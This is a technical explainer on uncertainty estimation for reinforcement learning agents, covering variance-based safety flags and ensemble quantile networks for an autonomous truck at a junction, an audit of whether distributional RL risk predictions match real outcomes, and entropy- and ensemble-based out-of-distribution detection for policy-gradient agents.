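A variance flag overrides individual decisions without changing the policy. In the 2021 study, Hoel and colleagues trained an agent to maximise the ordinary mean return and computed the variance from 32 evenly spaced quantiles of the predicted return for the chosen action. They state their limits as standard deviations, so a limit of 2 allows a variance of up to 4.

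Users can change the limit after training, whereas each new α required about 24 more hours of training on a desktop computer. However, a flag requires a fallback, which is available to a truck in front of a stop line but not in most Atari games. CVaR depends only on how bad the worst returns are, while variance rises as much for an unexpectedly good return as for an equally unexpected bad one.

A simplified case shows what the limits mean. Suppose an action leads to a return of −10 with probability p and otherwise to +10. The mean is 10(1 − 2p) and the mean of the squares is 100, so:

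variance = 100 − 100(1 − 2p)² = 400p(1 − p)

A limit of 3 allows a variance of 9, which corresponds to a collision chance of about 2.3%. A limit of 2 allows a chance of about 1%, and a limit of 1 allows about 0.25%. Halving the limit therefore cuts the allowed chance to roughly a quarter.

These percentages are rough because the real problem is more complicated. Discounting shrinks distant returns, so the same limit allows a higher chance of a crash that is further off. If the outcome is four seconds away, the returns are 8.1 and −8.1, and a limit of 2 allows a 1.5% chance of a crash. At twelve seconds it allows 3.6%. Waiting times also add variance. A truck that is equally likely to need 5 or 30 seconds, with no risk of a crash, has returns of 7.7 or 2.1 and a standard deviation of 2.8, which is above a limit of 2 and would be flagged. Each near miss also subtracts 10 points without ending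 the episode, so returns can fall between the two extremes or below −10.

The number of quantiles matters more. The lowest of the 32 is at 1/32, or 3.1%. If the collision chance were 1%, a perfect network would output +10 for all 32, and the variance would be zero. Once the chance passed 3.1%, one value would become −10 and the standard deviation would jump to 3.5, so limits of 1, 2 and 3 would flag the same decisions. In the experiments, they flagged different decisions, presumably because real networks smooth out the sudden drop and because delays add variance.

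The loss can also make the learned spread too small. The truck study used a common variant that squares small errors to smooth the training. Squaring pulls the estimates towards the mean, and the study squared errors of up to 10 in a problem where returns mostly lie between −10 and 10. If a return has a 10% chance of being −10 and is otherwise +10, its true variance is 36, but the values that minimise this loss have a variance of only about 21. *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports a more extreme case, in which all errors were squared. An agent that treated the learned values as possible returns underestimated the variance, and its distribution soon shrank to a single point.

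### Ensemble Quantile Networks

The spread of one network's return distribution does not show whether the network has had enough training. Dabney and colleagues said in 2017 that the distribution represents randomness in the environment, not uncertainty about the estimate. In an unfamiliar state, the network still outputs quantiles, and they may lie close together around a wrong value.

Ensemble Quantile Networks, or EQN, is the method that Hoel and colleagues built to cover both. It trains ten implicit quantile networks in the same way as the value ensembles, except that each trainable network and its random prior now also take τ as an input. The study set β, the weight of the priors, to 300. For one state and action, the ten members and 32 quantiles give 320 numbers, from which the agent computes two scores:

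aleatoric variance = variance across the 32 quantiles, after averaging each quantile over the ten members

epistemic variance = variance across the ten members, after averaging each member's 32 quantiles

Each score has its own limit. If both scores are below their limits, the agent takes the action with the highest overall mean. Otherwise, it uses the fallback. Each decision takes 320 passes through a network, though Hoel notes in the thesis that the networks are small and the passes can run in parallel.

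A made-up ensemble with three members and four quantiles shows how the scores behave:

| Situation | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar gamble | −8, 8, 8, 8 | −8, 8, 8, 8 | −8, 8, 8, 8 | 48 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar car | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | −4, −4, −4, −4 | 0 | 24 |
| One member predicts a possible crash | −8, 8, 8, 8 | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 5.3 | 3.6 |

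The last row shows a weakness in EQN, which dilutes the predicted crash by averaging the quantiles before it computes the variance. Member 1's distribution has a variance of 48 and the other two have none, so the average variance is 16, but EQN gives only 5.3. With an aleatoric limit of 3, meaning a variance of 9, the decision passes, although it would fail if the agent averaged the three variances. Averaging the variances also has a theoretical advantage, because 16 plus 3.6 is exactly the variance of all twelve numbers, whereas EQN's two scores don't add up to that total.

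*Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* also averages the quantiles first, and traces this way of splitting the variance to Clements and colleagues (2020). *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) averages the members' variances.

### Sparse and dense traffic

Hoel and colleagues trained every agent for three million steps and tested it on 1,000 new episodes, repeating this with five random seeds. The truck starts 200 metres from the junction. The crossing cars have target speeds of 10 to 15 metres per second and either go straight or turn right. A new car appears every ten seconds on average in sparse traffic and every two seconds in dense traffic, where the obstacles are also further from the junction.

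The sparse test compared ways of training, without flags. Training with α = 0.5 cut collisions from 10.8% to 0.1% and raised the mean crossing time from 15.8 to 24.0 seconds, compared with the ordinary distributional agent. Plain DQN performed almost the same as the ordinary distributional agent, at 10.7% and 15.9 seconds, so learning the distribution did not by itself make the truck safer. In one episode where the ordinary agent crashed and the one trained with α = 0.5 didn't, both had predicted a small chance, under 10%, of a negative return, but they weighted it differently.

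Dense traffic allowed a comparison of cautious training with both flags:

| Agent | Collisions | Mean crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 4.0% | 31.7 s |
| One quantile network, no flag | 1.7% | 33.0 s |
| One quantile network, trained with α = 0.5 | 0.6% | 37.0 s |
| One quantile network, trained with α = 0.1 | 0.2% | 45.0 s |
| One quantile network, aleatoric limit 2 | 0.2% | 39.2 s |
| One quantile network, aleatoric limit 1 | 0.0% | 61.2 s |
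| EQN, no flag | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| EQN, aleatoric limit 3 | 0.6% | 33.8 s |
| EQN, aleatoric limit 2 | 0.5% | 38.4 s |
| EQN, aleatoric limit 1.5 | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| EQN, aleatoric limit 1 | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
| EQN, aleatoric limit 1.5 and epistemic limit 1 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

Cautious training and flagging can each reduce the single network's collision rate to 0.2%, but the flagged agent crosses almost six seconds faster. A likely reason is that a flag slows the truck only at the decisions it marks, while a low α changes how the agent rates every action.

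For EQN, tightening the aleatoric limit reduces collisions from 0.9% to 0.0% but more than doubles the crossing time, from 32.0 to 71.1 seconds. The last step, from a limit of 1.5 to 1, removes the remaining 0.3% of collisions and adds 24 seconds, the largest increase of any step. Keeping the limit at 1.5 and adding an epistemic limit achieves the same reduction and adds less than two seconds. Hoel and colleagues attribute this to rare situations in which the networks still disagreed, even though the traffic was of the same kind as in training. This is the study's best evidence for keeping two separate scores, because a single stricter limit prevented the same share of collisions only by also stopping the truck in many ordinary risky situations.

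The evidence is still limited. The study reports only one such pair of limits for familiar traffic, and 0.3% is about three crashes per thousand episodes. Even if 1,000 independent episodes produced no crashes, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3%. The five trained agents all faced the same 1,000 episodes, so their combined results provide less information than 5,000 different episodes would.

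### Cars faster than in training

In another test, the top speed of the crossing cars increased in steps from 15 to 25 metres per second. The truck started close to the junction at 7 metres per second, with a clear view, so that hidden cars would not affect the result.

Without an epistemic limit, collisions increased with the speed of the cars for both the plain value ensemble and EQN. A strict enough limit reduced the value ensemble's collisions to almost zero and stopped EQN's from rising. Instead of colliding, the truck was more and more often still waiting when the episode timed out after 100 seconds. The limit also prevented a few collisions at 15 metres per second, the speed used in training.

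The starting position made the fallback easy to use, because the truck can stop in about 8 metres from 7 metres per second, compared with 37.5 metres from its full speed of 15 metres per second. The timeouts also show how little the agent can do after a flag. It waits because it has no better way of judging gaps between fast cars. On a road where all the cars drive that fast, it might never cross.

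How well the ensemble detected danger depended on its settings, but tests in familiar traffic would not show this. In familiar dense traffic, the agent using the value ensemble crashed in 3.0% of episodes with three members, 1.5% with ten and 1.9% with thirty, an effect Hoel and colleagues considered small. With faster cars, however, ensembles with too few members or too small a β produced too little spread to identify dangerous situations. Too large a β makes it hard for the trainable networks to compensate for the priors.

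EQN took 96 hours to train, compared with 12 for DQN, 24 for the single quantile network and 72 for the value ensemble. Hoel expects such agents to reduce how often a separate safety system has to intervene, but writes that they "cannot independently guarantee safety".

### Scores based on the worst returns

Some newer systems compute both the epistemic and the aleatoric score from only the worst returns, so that an unexpectedly good outcome does not count as risk. Li and colleagues train five quantile networks with random priors for simulated intersections without traffic lights, and their policy maximises the mean of the worst quarter of returns. Their epistemic score is the standard deviation of the five networks' estimates of that mean. Their aleatoric score comes from the variance within the worst quarter, averaged over the networks.

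Measuring variance only within the worst quarter of returns solves one problem but worsens another, because the variance can now be zero even when a crash is far from certain. In the simplified case with returns of +10 and −10, the variance of the full distribution comes close to zero only when a crash is almost certain. The variance within the worst quarter reaches zero as soon as the chance of a crash is 25%, because that quarter then consists entirely of crashes. The policy should avoid such an action if it has a better one, but if every option is that dangerous, the aleatoric score gives no warning.

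The system also trains all five members towards the average of their predictions for the next state. As with value ensembles, this shared target prevents disagreement about later states from carrying back to earlier ones. The epistemic score may therefore rise only once the agent has reached the unfamiliar situation.

Li and colleagues object to fixed thresholds because they depend on the scenario and on the designer's choice. *Uncertainty-Aware Safety-Critical Decision and Control for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, adds that braking as a fallback can hold up traffic. Both systems use the uncertainty score to gradually adjust a safety filter, which corrects actions that would bring the vehicle too close to others. In the 2026 tests, the two versions of the system completed about 92% of ordinary trips, with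 collisions or other violations in 4.5% and 5.8%. A distributional agent without the filter completed 80.8%, with violations in 14.6%. Recovery RL, a method that switches to a recovery policy at a fixed threshold, got stuck in 42.0% of trips. This suggests that a badly placed threshold can do a lot of harm, but Recovery RL also lacks the distributional networks, so the comparison does not isolate the threshold's effect.

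*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* keeps the threshold but sets it at the 90th percentile of the scores in a separate set of episodes, so rescaling the rewards changes the scores and the threshold together. In fairly dense simulated traffic, stopping the vehicle whenever its aleatoric score crossed the threshold raised the success rate from 73.5% to 76%. The standard deviation between runs was 4.8 points, so the gain could be due to chance. When training used a different epistemic score, the agent with the flag succeeded in 71% of episodes, compared with 72.6% for the best agent of that type without a flag.

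## Whether predicted risk matches real risk

Limiting the spread of predicted returns prevents crashes only if the predictions are wide where actual outcomes vary. Prasad (2026) tested this in *Auditing the Risk Claims of Distributional Reinforcement Learning* by restarting simple video games thousands of times from the same state and comparing the resulting returns with the agent's predictions. Most of the largest predicted differences in risk were false. Prasad lists the 2021 junction study among work that relies on such predictions without checking them.

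### The excess Wasserstein gap

A predicted distribution can be wrong without affecting any decision, for instance if the returns of every action are too low by the same amount. Prasad therefore looked for states in which the two actions with the highest Q-values differ in a way that could change a cautious user's choice. The measure is the excess Wasserstein gap:

gap = W₁ − |mean return of action 1 − mean return of action 2|

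W₁ is the Wasserstein distance. It is the average distance between two actions' predicted returns when each action's returns are sorted and paired in order, from lowest to highest.

For example, suppose waiting always returns 5.4 for the truck, while going returns 8.1 with 90% probability and −8.1, a crash, with 10% probability. With ten quantiles per action, nine pairs are 2.7 apart and one pair is 13.5 apart, so W₁ is 3.78. The means differ by 1.08, so the gap between W₁ and the difference in means is 2.7. If going could never end in a crash, both would be 2.7 and the gap would be zero.

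The gap is zero whenever one action is at least as good as the other at every quantile. Any risk measure under which higher returns are better then ranks the two actions the same way, however wide their distributions are. A positive gap means that each action is better at some quantiles, so the choice can depend on how much the user fears bad outcomes.

### Two thousand futures per action

Prasad trained 33 agents on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games on a 10-by-10 grid. Fifteen agents used fixed quantiles (QR-DQN), nine used C51 and nine used implicit quantile networks. In these games, objects appear at random, and there is a 10% chance that the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of using the new one.

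For each agent, Prasad collected 2,000 different states, ranked them by predicted gap and tested 49, of which 14 came from the top 2%. Each test restarted the game from the chosen state 2,000 times per action. After each restart, the action was forced once, and then the agent played on, always taking the action it rated highest. The restarts drew on up to 16 saved visits to the same state, so that facts missing from the agent's observation could vary.

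Two earlier versions of this audit gave convincing but wrong results. In the first, copying the game also copied its random number generator, so every restart from a saved copy replayed the same future. This made real risk seem absent everywhere and all the predicted trade-offs look false. Prasad noticed the error because a game with randomly appearing objects had become impossibly predictable. Giving each restart a new random seed fixed the error.

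The second version made the opposite mistake, measuring a gap above zero even when the true gap was zero. This happens because two samples from the same distribution never match exactly, and the absolute differences in W₁ do not cancel out. The average false gap shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of restarts. In one Breakout state, it was about 0.07 with 200 restarts, and one in twenty false gaps exceeded 0.22. Prasad had counted every gap above 0.05 as real, and so had mistaken noise for confirmation of two thirds of the predicted trade-offs.

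The final audit therefore compares each result with the noise in that state. It confirms a trade-off if the measured gap is larger than the gaps between random halves of a single action's returns. It refutes a prediction if the predicted gap is above the 97.5th percentile of the gaps obtained by resampling the measured returns. Both tests correct for the large number of states. The audit can typically detect real gaps above about 0.07. A refutation shows only that the predicted gap is too large, so a trade-off may still exist.

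### Mostly false alarms

| Method | Game | Refuted, top 2% of predicted gaps | Refuted, the rest | Correlation of predicted and measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed quantiles | Breakout | 84% | 20% | 0.02 |
| Fixed quantiles | Seaquest | 84% | 15% | −0.01 |
| Fixed quantiles | Asterix | 66% | 5% | −0.04 |
| C51 | Breakout | 81% | 10% | 0.02 |
| C51 | Seaquest | 95% | 16% | 0.05 |
| C51 | Asterix | 57% | 5% | −0.11 |
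| Implicit quantiles | Breakout | 64% | 7% | 0.08 |
| Implicit quantiles | Seaquest | 79% | 7% | −0.11 |
| Implicit quantiles | Asterix | 40% | 8% | −0.08 |

After the correction, the audit confirmed no trade-off in any of the 1,617 states behind this table.

The higher refutation rate in the top 2% is weaker evidence than it appears, because if real gaps are close to zero, only large predictions can be proved too large. Prasad checked this by shuffling each fixed-quantile agent's predicted gaps among its tested states. In the top group, the refutation rate was 81% for the shuffled predictions and 79% for the real ones, so the agents did no better than chance at choosing which states got their largest predicted gaps. Ranking predictions by size also selects the largest errors, just as choosing the highest Q-value favours overestimates.

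The near-zero correlations should also be interpreted cautiously, because games with almost no real trade-offs leave the predictions almost nothing to correlate with. The results are strong evidence that these agents predict risks that don't exist, but they provide little evidence about whether the agents would miss real risks.

The clearest errors come from Breakout, in states where the ball is already lost. All 2,000 futures had the same return, yet the agents predicted wide distributions that crossed each other, with gaps of up to 0.44. Such states made up a fifth of the top group in Breakout for the fixed-quantile agents. In theory, the variance of returns falls to zero once a failure is certain, but a trained network may still predict a spread.

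Prasad also tested a published agent that plays the full Atari version of Breakout well. The audit refuted all 14 of its largest predicted gaps, which averaged 0.184 against a measured average of 0.000. On the full version of Seaquest, the predicted gaps were tiny, and the audit refuted only 2 of 14. Both agents had trained without randomly repeated actions, so their predicted spread could not reflect that source of randomness. These results show how large the false spread can get, but they are not an independent replication.

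### Choosing the safer action

The audit also tested whether the predictions identified the safer action. From each agent's top 2%, Prasad took the states in which the restarts showed a clear difference between the two actions in CVaR, here the mean of the worst tenth of returns. The table gives the share of these states in which the action that was safer in the restarts had the higher predicted CVaR, and then the share in which it had the higher predicted mean, which ignores risk.

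| Method | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed quantiles | 81%, 44% | 34%, 63% | 52%, 48% |
| C51 | 65%, 71% | 28%, 56% | 36%, 57% |
| Implicit quantiles | 79%, 42% | 51%, 49% | 47%, 73% |

With fixed quantiles, the predicted CVaR was a good guide to real risk in Breakout but did worse than random guessing in Seaquest, at 34%. The test covered only 27 states in Breakout and 35 in Seaquest, and random guessing would score 34% or lower about one time in twenty. But for the worst quarter of returns, the share in Seaquest fell to 24%, which is very unlikely to be chance. Prasad found no rule for deciding in advance whether to trust the predicted risk in a given game.

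Part of this test probably measures ordinary errors in the Q-values. Since real trade-offs were so rare, the safer action in most of these states must also have had the higher true mean. Accurate Q-values would have identified that action nearly every time, but the learned Q-values did so in only 44% of the Breakout states. In that game, the low quantiles apparently contained information about the better action that was missing from the means.

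### A corridor of known gambles

An audit may fail to confirm an agent's predicted risks because the audit itself cannot detect a match. Prasad therefore built a ten-step corridor in which the correct answers are known. At each step the agent chooses between a certain reward of 0.5 and a coin toss that pays 0.5 + g or 0.5 − g. The size of the gamble, g, ranges from 0 to 2 and is visible to the agent. Both actions have the same mean reward, so choosing the coin toss when g is above 0 adds risk without changing the average reward.

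In the corridor, the same audit confirmed 143 of 147 trade-offs (97%), and the four exceptions were steps with nothing to gamble. Predicted and measured gaps correlated at 0.92, and the predicted CVaR identified the safer action at least 99% of the time. In a second version, with gambles between 0.05 and 0.4, the audit confirmed at least 96% of trade-offs at every size. Weak tests therefore don't explain why the audit confirmed nothing in the games, at least for trade-offs of this size. The corridor results also show that this kind of network can learn real differences in risk.

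This problem is easier than a game, though, because the gamble is visible and its reward comes immediately, so the network can learn the spread directly from the rewards. In Breakout, a risky move may have consequences only many steps later, and the network learns about them through its own predictions for the states in between. Prasad concedes that the audit has no known answers to check against for tasks where faint risks depend on complicated dynamics.

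Even in the corridor, the network understated the risk by more than half, though it ranked the gambles correctly. For gambles of 0.4, the measured gap averaged 0.35 and the predicted gap 0.165. For gambles of 0.1, the measured gap averaged 0.082 and the predicted gap 0.018.

### Where the false spread comes from

Prasad attributes the false spread to training the network on its own predictions while the policy keeps changing. All three learning methods train this way, and they all failed.

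More training did not lower the refutation rate in the top group. In Breakout, it was 81% after 500,000 steps and 83% after three million, while the average score rose from 8.6 to 14.4. The agents also disagreed with each other: when one predicted a large gap, others trained on the same game typically reproduced only 3.8% of its size. Prasad sees this as an instance of learned distributions mixing chance in the environment with uncertainty from limited data, a problem that Clements, Robaglia and colleagues (2019) had tried to solve. However, the false spread is an odd kind of epistemic uncertainty, because it differs between training runs but doesn't shrink with training.

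Learned distributions do better when the training targets are real returns. In *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Groom, Darvariu and colleagues (2026) gave C51 and an implicit quantile network samples of the true returns in a toy problem where the right action depended on the upper tail. Both chose the right action in every state. Prasad retrained the game agents on measured returns and roughly halved the error in states left out of the retraining, but the share of refuted gaps there did not fall. So the networks can represent the distributions, but a little retraining on true returns doesn't correct the comparison between actions.

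A fixed policy and a small table of states, with no neural network, also make the problem easier. *Online Inference for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computed 95% confidence intervals for return quantiles in a 15-state model of blood sugar control. The intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time for two of the three ways of sampling the data.

### Calibrated but uninformative

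Prasad's first of three repairs was to train agents to maximise the mean of the worst quarter of their returns. The audit still refuted 88% to 98% of these agents' largest gaps and confirmed none. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (Lim and Malik, 2022) showed a separate problem with such training, which is that the usual way of choosing actions by CVaR during training may optimise neither the CVaR of the total return nor a CVaR applied again at each step.

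The second repair averaged the quantiles of five networks. The refutation rate in the top group fell from 95% for a single member to 81% for the ensemble in Breakout and from 95% to 57% in Asterix, but only from 100% to 98% in Seaquest. The audit confirmed eight trade-offs in Breakout and none in the other games. Ensemble Quantile Networks average quantiles in the same way, but they also have random priors and separate replay buffers, which Prasad's ensemble lacked.

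The third repair, recalibration, rescales the predictions to match measured results. A score is calibrated if its values are right on average, so that when the predicted gap is 0.2, the real gaps average 0.2. It is informative if it is higher where the real gap is higher. A score can be calibrated without being informative. For example, if it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day is calibrated, but the forecast doesn't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

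Suppose four states have predicted gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and real gaps of 0.04, 0.00, 0.03 and 0.01. The best rescaling that never reverses the order of the predictions turns all four into 0.02. The result is calibrated, but it no longer distinguishes the states. Rescaling can change the sizes of the predictions, but it cannot recover the right order if the predicted order is unrelated to the real one.

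Recalibration cut the refutation rate in Breakout from 82% to 23% by shrinking the largest gaps to 12% of their size, and it left no real trade-offs among the predictions. In the corridor, the same procedure kept at least 98% of the real trade-offs. Prasad concludes that the game agents' predictions lack information about risk. That is true of these games, but they contain so few real trade-offs that even a network able to rank real risks could have produced the same result. A fairer test would need a game with both real and false trade-offs.

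This audit did not test other corrections. Stutts, Erricolo and colleagues (2024), in *Echoes of Socratic Doubt*, build calibration into the training of a quantile network, and *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) constructs prediction intervals around estimated returns. With these methods too, intervals can contain the true return at the stated rate and still be equally wide in safe and dangerous states.

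### What this means for the driving experiments

The junction study used the spread of a single action's returns, while the audit compares two actions. If going and waiting each had a 10% chance of returning −8.1 and a 90% chance of returning 8.1, the gap between them would be zero, but each would have a variance of about 24, and a variance limit would rightly flag both. A network could therefore fail the audit and still flag risky decisions usefully.

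Other evidence, such as the lost-ball states, concerns the spread itself. *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Haußmann and Kandemir, 2026) compared predicted and actual returns in four simulated robot tasks. It removed any error in the mean and divided the remaining distance by the true standard deviation, so a prediction with no spread would score 1. Implicit quantile networks scored 0.73, 1.05, 3.99 and 10.36, so in two tasks they were much worse than predicting no spread. The paper's own method was better in all four tasks but still scored 2.25 in one. These tasks involve little chance, so a modest absolute error can produce a high ratio.

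Haußmann and Kandemir also found that some methods underestimate risk, which is the more dangerous error. In a small test problem, a risky action had a 1 in 200 chance of causing a catastrophe two steps later. Methods that represent the distribution of returns by 128 equally likely values underestimated this probability by a factor of more than 100, because each value stands for a probability of 1 in 128, which is larger than 1 in 200. Haußmann and Kandemir's method, which learns a continuous density, came close to the true probability.

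Unlike the games, the junction has large real risks. The network may well have learned a real signal there, as it did in the corridor, but it may also have underestimated the size of the risk. If it predicted only half the true standard deviation, a limit of 2 would allow a crash probability of about 4%, instead of about 1%, in the simplified case with returns of +10 and −10.

The best evidence for the driving flags is still that they prevented collisions. Part of this effect could come from the stopping itself, since a truck waiting at the line has a better view of the crossing road and more time to see a car coming. Comparing the flags with equally frequent stops at random moments would show how much the predicted variance contributes.

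The audit would also be feasible at the junction, because a simulator can restart from any saved state. Prasad's tests on the small games and the corridor, including training, cost less than $9 in computing time. If a state had a true crash probability of 1%, 2,000 restarts would produce about 20 crashes, enough to distinguish it from a state with a probability of 4%. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published such a test for driving or a reply to the audit.

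## Uncertainty read from the policy itself

Ensemble disagreement and return distributions both start from estimated values for each action, which policy-gradient agents don't output. The simplest score for these agents is the policy entropy, which measures how evenly the action probabilities are spread:

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

If four actions have probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the first contributes about 0.03 to the entropy and the other three 0.046 each, for a total of 0.17. If all four have a probability of 0.25, the entropy is ln 4, or about 1.39, the maximum for four actions. Calculating the entropy takes almost no extra computation, because the agent computes the probabilities anyway.

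### PEOC

Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) built a detector called PEOC on this score in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*. They reasoned that because acting well usually means not acting at random, training should lower the entropy in states the agent encounters during training and leave it higher elsewhere.

They tested the idea on CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels, in which the agent jumps over pits and enemies to reach a coin. They trained 40 agents, each on four levels for 2.5 million steps, and used only the 8 that reached the maximum return. States from an agent's four training levels counted as familiar, and states from newly generated levels as unfamiliar. For comparison, they also tested three general novelty detectors that examine the game images and ignore the policy.

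Entropy fell during training, as expected, but the final policy's entropy was a poor detector. Its median AUROC across the eight agents was 0.63, with a range of 0.52 to 0.76. The three comparison detectors had medians of 0.65, 0.65 and 0.69. The best detector was a copy of the policy saved after the first of 150 updates, with a median of 0.74.

That result is hard to reconcile with the reasoning behind PEOC. After one update, an agent has had less than 1% of its training, so its entropy can hardly show which states it has mastered. Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that the network first learns general features of the images and later concentrates on those that matter for reward. If so, the best version of PEOC is an image-novelty detector made from an early copy of the policy. The labels may also have lowered the final policy's score, because an agent that plays a new level well should have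 low entropy there, which the test counts as a missed detection.

### Why low entropy is not knowledge

Reward training pushes the probability of the best action towards 1, even when that action is only slightly better than the others. Suppose "go" has an expected reward of 8.1 and "stop" has 5.4. An agent that goes 80% of the time averages 7.56, one that goes 97% of the time averages 8.02, and one that always goes averages 8.1. Training would still push the agent towards "go" if its expected reward were only 5.5, or if that value already accounted for a one-in-ten chance of a crash. A probability near 1 therefore shows which action did better in training, but not how much better it did or how risky it is.

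Large language models show the same effect. They are also policies, because they output a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers train them further by rewarding correct answers. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model this way and tested it on competition mathematics. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its accuracy also improved, but a measure of how far confidence exceeded accuracy grew from 0.31 to 0.36.

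Ma and colleagues also argue that, without an entropy term in the objective, the best policy puts all its probability on a single correct answer. This is slightly too strong, since a policy can divide its probability between two equally good answers in any proportion and earn the same reward. Their argument about unfamiliar inputs matters more for flagging. A network's outputs change gradually with its inputs, so a policy that is nearly certain at a training input will also be nearly certain at similar inputs, even though the correct answer can change abruptly. A policy that assigns 97% probability to going when a car approaches at 15 metres per second may assign the same probability at 23.

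Designers often counteract the push with an entropy bonus, which adds c × entropy to the objective so that the agent keeps exploring. For a single decision, the probabilities that maximize this objective are proportional to exp(value / c). With values of 8.1 and 5.4, a c of 1 gives "go" a probability of 94% and an entropy of 0.24. Raising c to 3 changes these to 71% and 0.60, although the agent's experience is the same.

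Developers of language models also adjust the entropy bonus to keep training stable. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and the agent stopped exploring. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that a larger bonus prevented such a collapse more effectively and improved test results. When entropy drops sharply, *Long-MDR* (2026) returns to an earlier checkpoint and resumes training with a larger bonus. A trained agent's entropy depends partly on these choices, so a threshold tuned for one agent may not suit another.

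High entropy can be just as misleading, as with the two equally good ways round the obstacle. Probabilities of 0.49, 0.49, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.79, almost five times that of the confident policy above, though neither route is dangerous. Variance has a similar problem when the action is a steering angle. If the policy puts half its probability on steering left and half on steering right, the variance is large, and the mean is a straight course that the agent would never take. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) uses an entropy score designed to allow for several valid movements, and pairs it with a separate novelty detector.

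### Several policies in one network

Comparing several policies can distinguish a harmless choice from real disagreement. Suppose four policies each give left and right a probability of 50%, so they agree completely. If two of them instead gave left 99% and the other two gave right 99%, the average would still be 50% each, with the same entropy, but the policies would disagree sharply.

Monte Carlo dropout can also provide several policies from one network. It switches off a new random set of units on every pass, during and after training. Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues compared it with value ensembles in 2019. In *Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, Durasov, Bagautdinov and colleagues (2020) argue that the outputs often vary too little from pass to pass. The random sets overlap heavily, and since every unit must work with every other, training makes the outputs from different sets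 more alike.

Their alternative, Masksembles, draws a small number of masks before training and keeps them fixed. Each mask switches off certain units, and the remaining units form a sub-network. The designer controls how much the masks overlap. If each mask keeps 50 of 100 units, two masks share on average 25 of the 75 units they cover, an overlap of one third. If each keeps only 10, they share on average 1 of 19, or about 5%. Masks that keep every unit produce one ordinary network, masks without overlap produce something like an ensemble, and an unlimited number of masks produces dropout.

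Bykovets and colleagues compared these methods in 2022 using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. PPO trains only on steps the current policy has just taken, so using several policies at once is awkward. In their set-up, four sub-models act in separate copies of the environment and train on the pooled steps, so each sub-model gets three quarters of its data from the others. Greater differences between the sub-models can make their disagreement more informative, but they also make the others' data less suitable for training each sub-model.

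The study computed two scores. Policy uncertainty is the standard deviation of the policies' raw outputs for each action, averaged over the actions. Value uncertainty is the standard deviation of the critics' estimates for the state. If all four policies brake but the critics disagree about how the episode will end, only value uncertainty is high. Value uncertainty applies to the state as a whole, so it can't show which action is safer. In one task with a four-legged robot, value uncertainty was high at the start of each episode, when the robot was still in the air and no action made much difference.

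### Detection and reward

The tests used four simulated robots and four Atari games. To create unfamiliar states, Bykovets and colleagues changed the gravity, friction, wind resistance or size of the robots' limbs in the simulations. For the games, they took frames from recordings of people playing advanced levels that the agents had never reached. Each cell in the table gives the agent's reward as a percentage of plain PPO's, followed by the AUROC of value uncertainty and of policy uncertainty.

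| Task | Masksembles | Monte Carlo dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 87%; 0.76, 0.73 | 66%; 0.40, 0.37 | 23%; 0.74, 0.82 |
| Ant | 94%; 0.82, 0.84 | 48%; 0.31, 0.43 | 19%; 0.17, 0.53 |
| Walker2d | 79%; 0.76, 0.70 | 22%; 0.40, 0.68 | 4%; 0.97, 0.98 |
| Swimmer | 85%; 0.88, 0.85 | 44%; 0.87, 0.62 | 15%; 0.93, 0.83 |
| Seaquest | 90%; 0.82, 0.79 | 88%; 0.81, 0.91 | 3%; 0.51, 0.51 |
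| Ms. Pac-Man | 77%; 0.73, 0.86 | 90%; 0.93, 0.74 | 9%; 0.59, 0.40 |
| Berzerk | 111%; 0.78, 0.77 | 96%; 0.57, 0.63 | 44%; 0.51, 0.46 |
| Space Invaders | 68%; 0.58, 0.58 | 82%; 0.58, 0.60 | 31%; 0.49, 0.47 |

Masksembles was the most consistent, with an average AUROC of about 0.77 for both scores, compared with 0.61 to 0.63 for the other two methods. However, it reduced reward in seven of the eight tasks. Dropout scored well below 0.5 on some robots. Its uncertainty there was usually lower in the altered world than in the normal one, so a flag based on it would be worse than random. The ensemble's 0.98 on Walker2d is misleading because that agent had collapsed to 4% of the normal reward, and its familiar states varied so little that almost anything else looked different.

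In the four games, entropy identified unreliable decisions about as well as guessing, with an AUROC of only 0.45 to 0.53 for even the best of the methods. Entropy could not have worked for the robots because their policies output a bell curve for each movement, and its width, which determines the entropy, is the same in every state.

The study tested 190 configurations for each combination of method and robot task to examine the trade-off between reward and detection. Adding sub-models improved detection, while reward stayed flat or fell slightly. Masksembles had the most configurations that did well on both. The unfamiliar states in this search were ordinary ones with random noise added, which are easier to recognise than states produced by altered physics.

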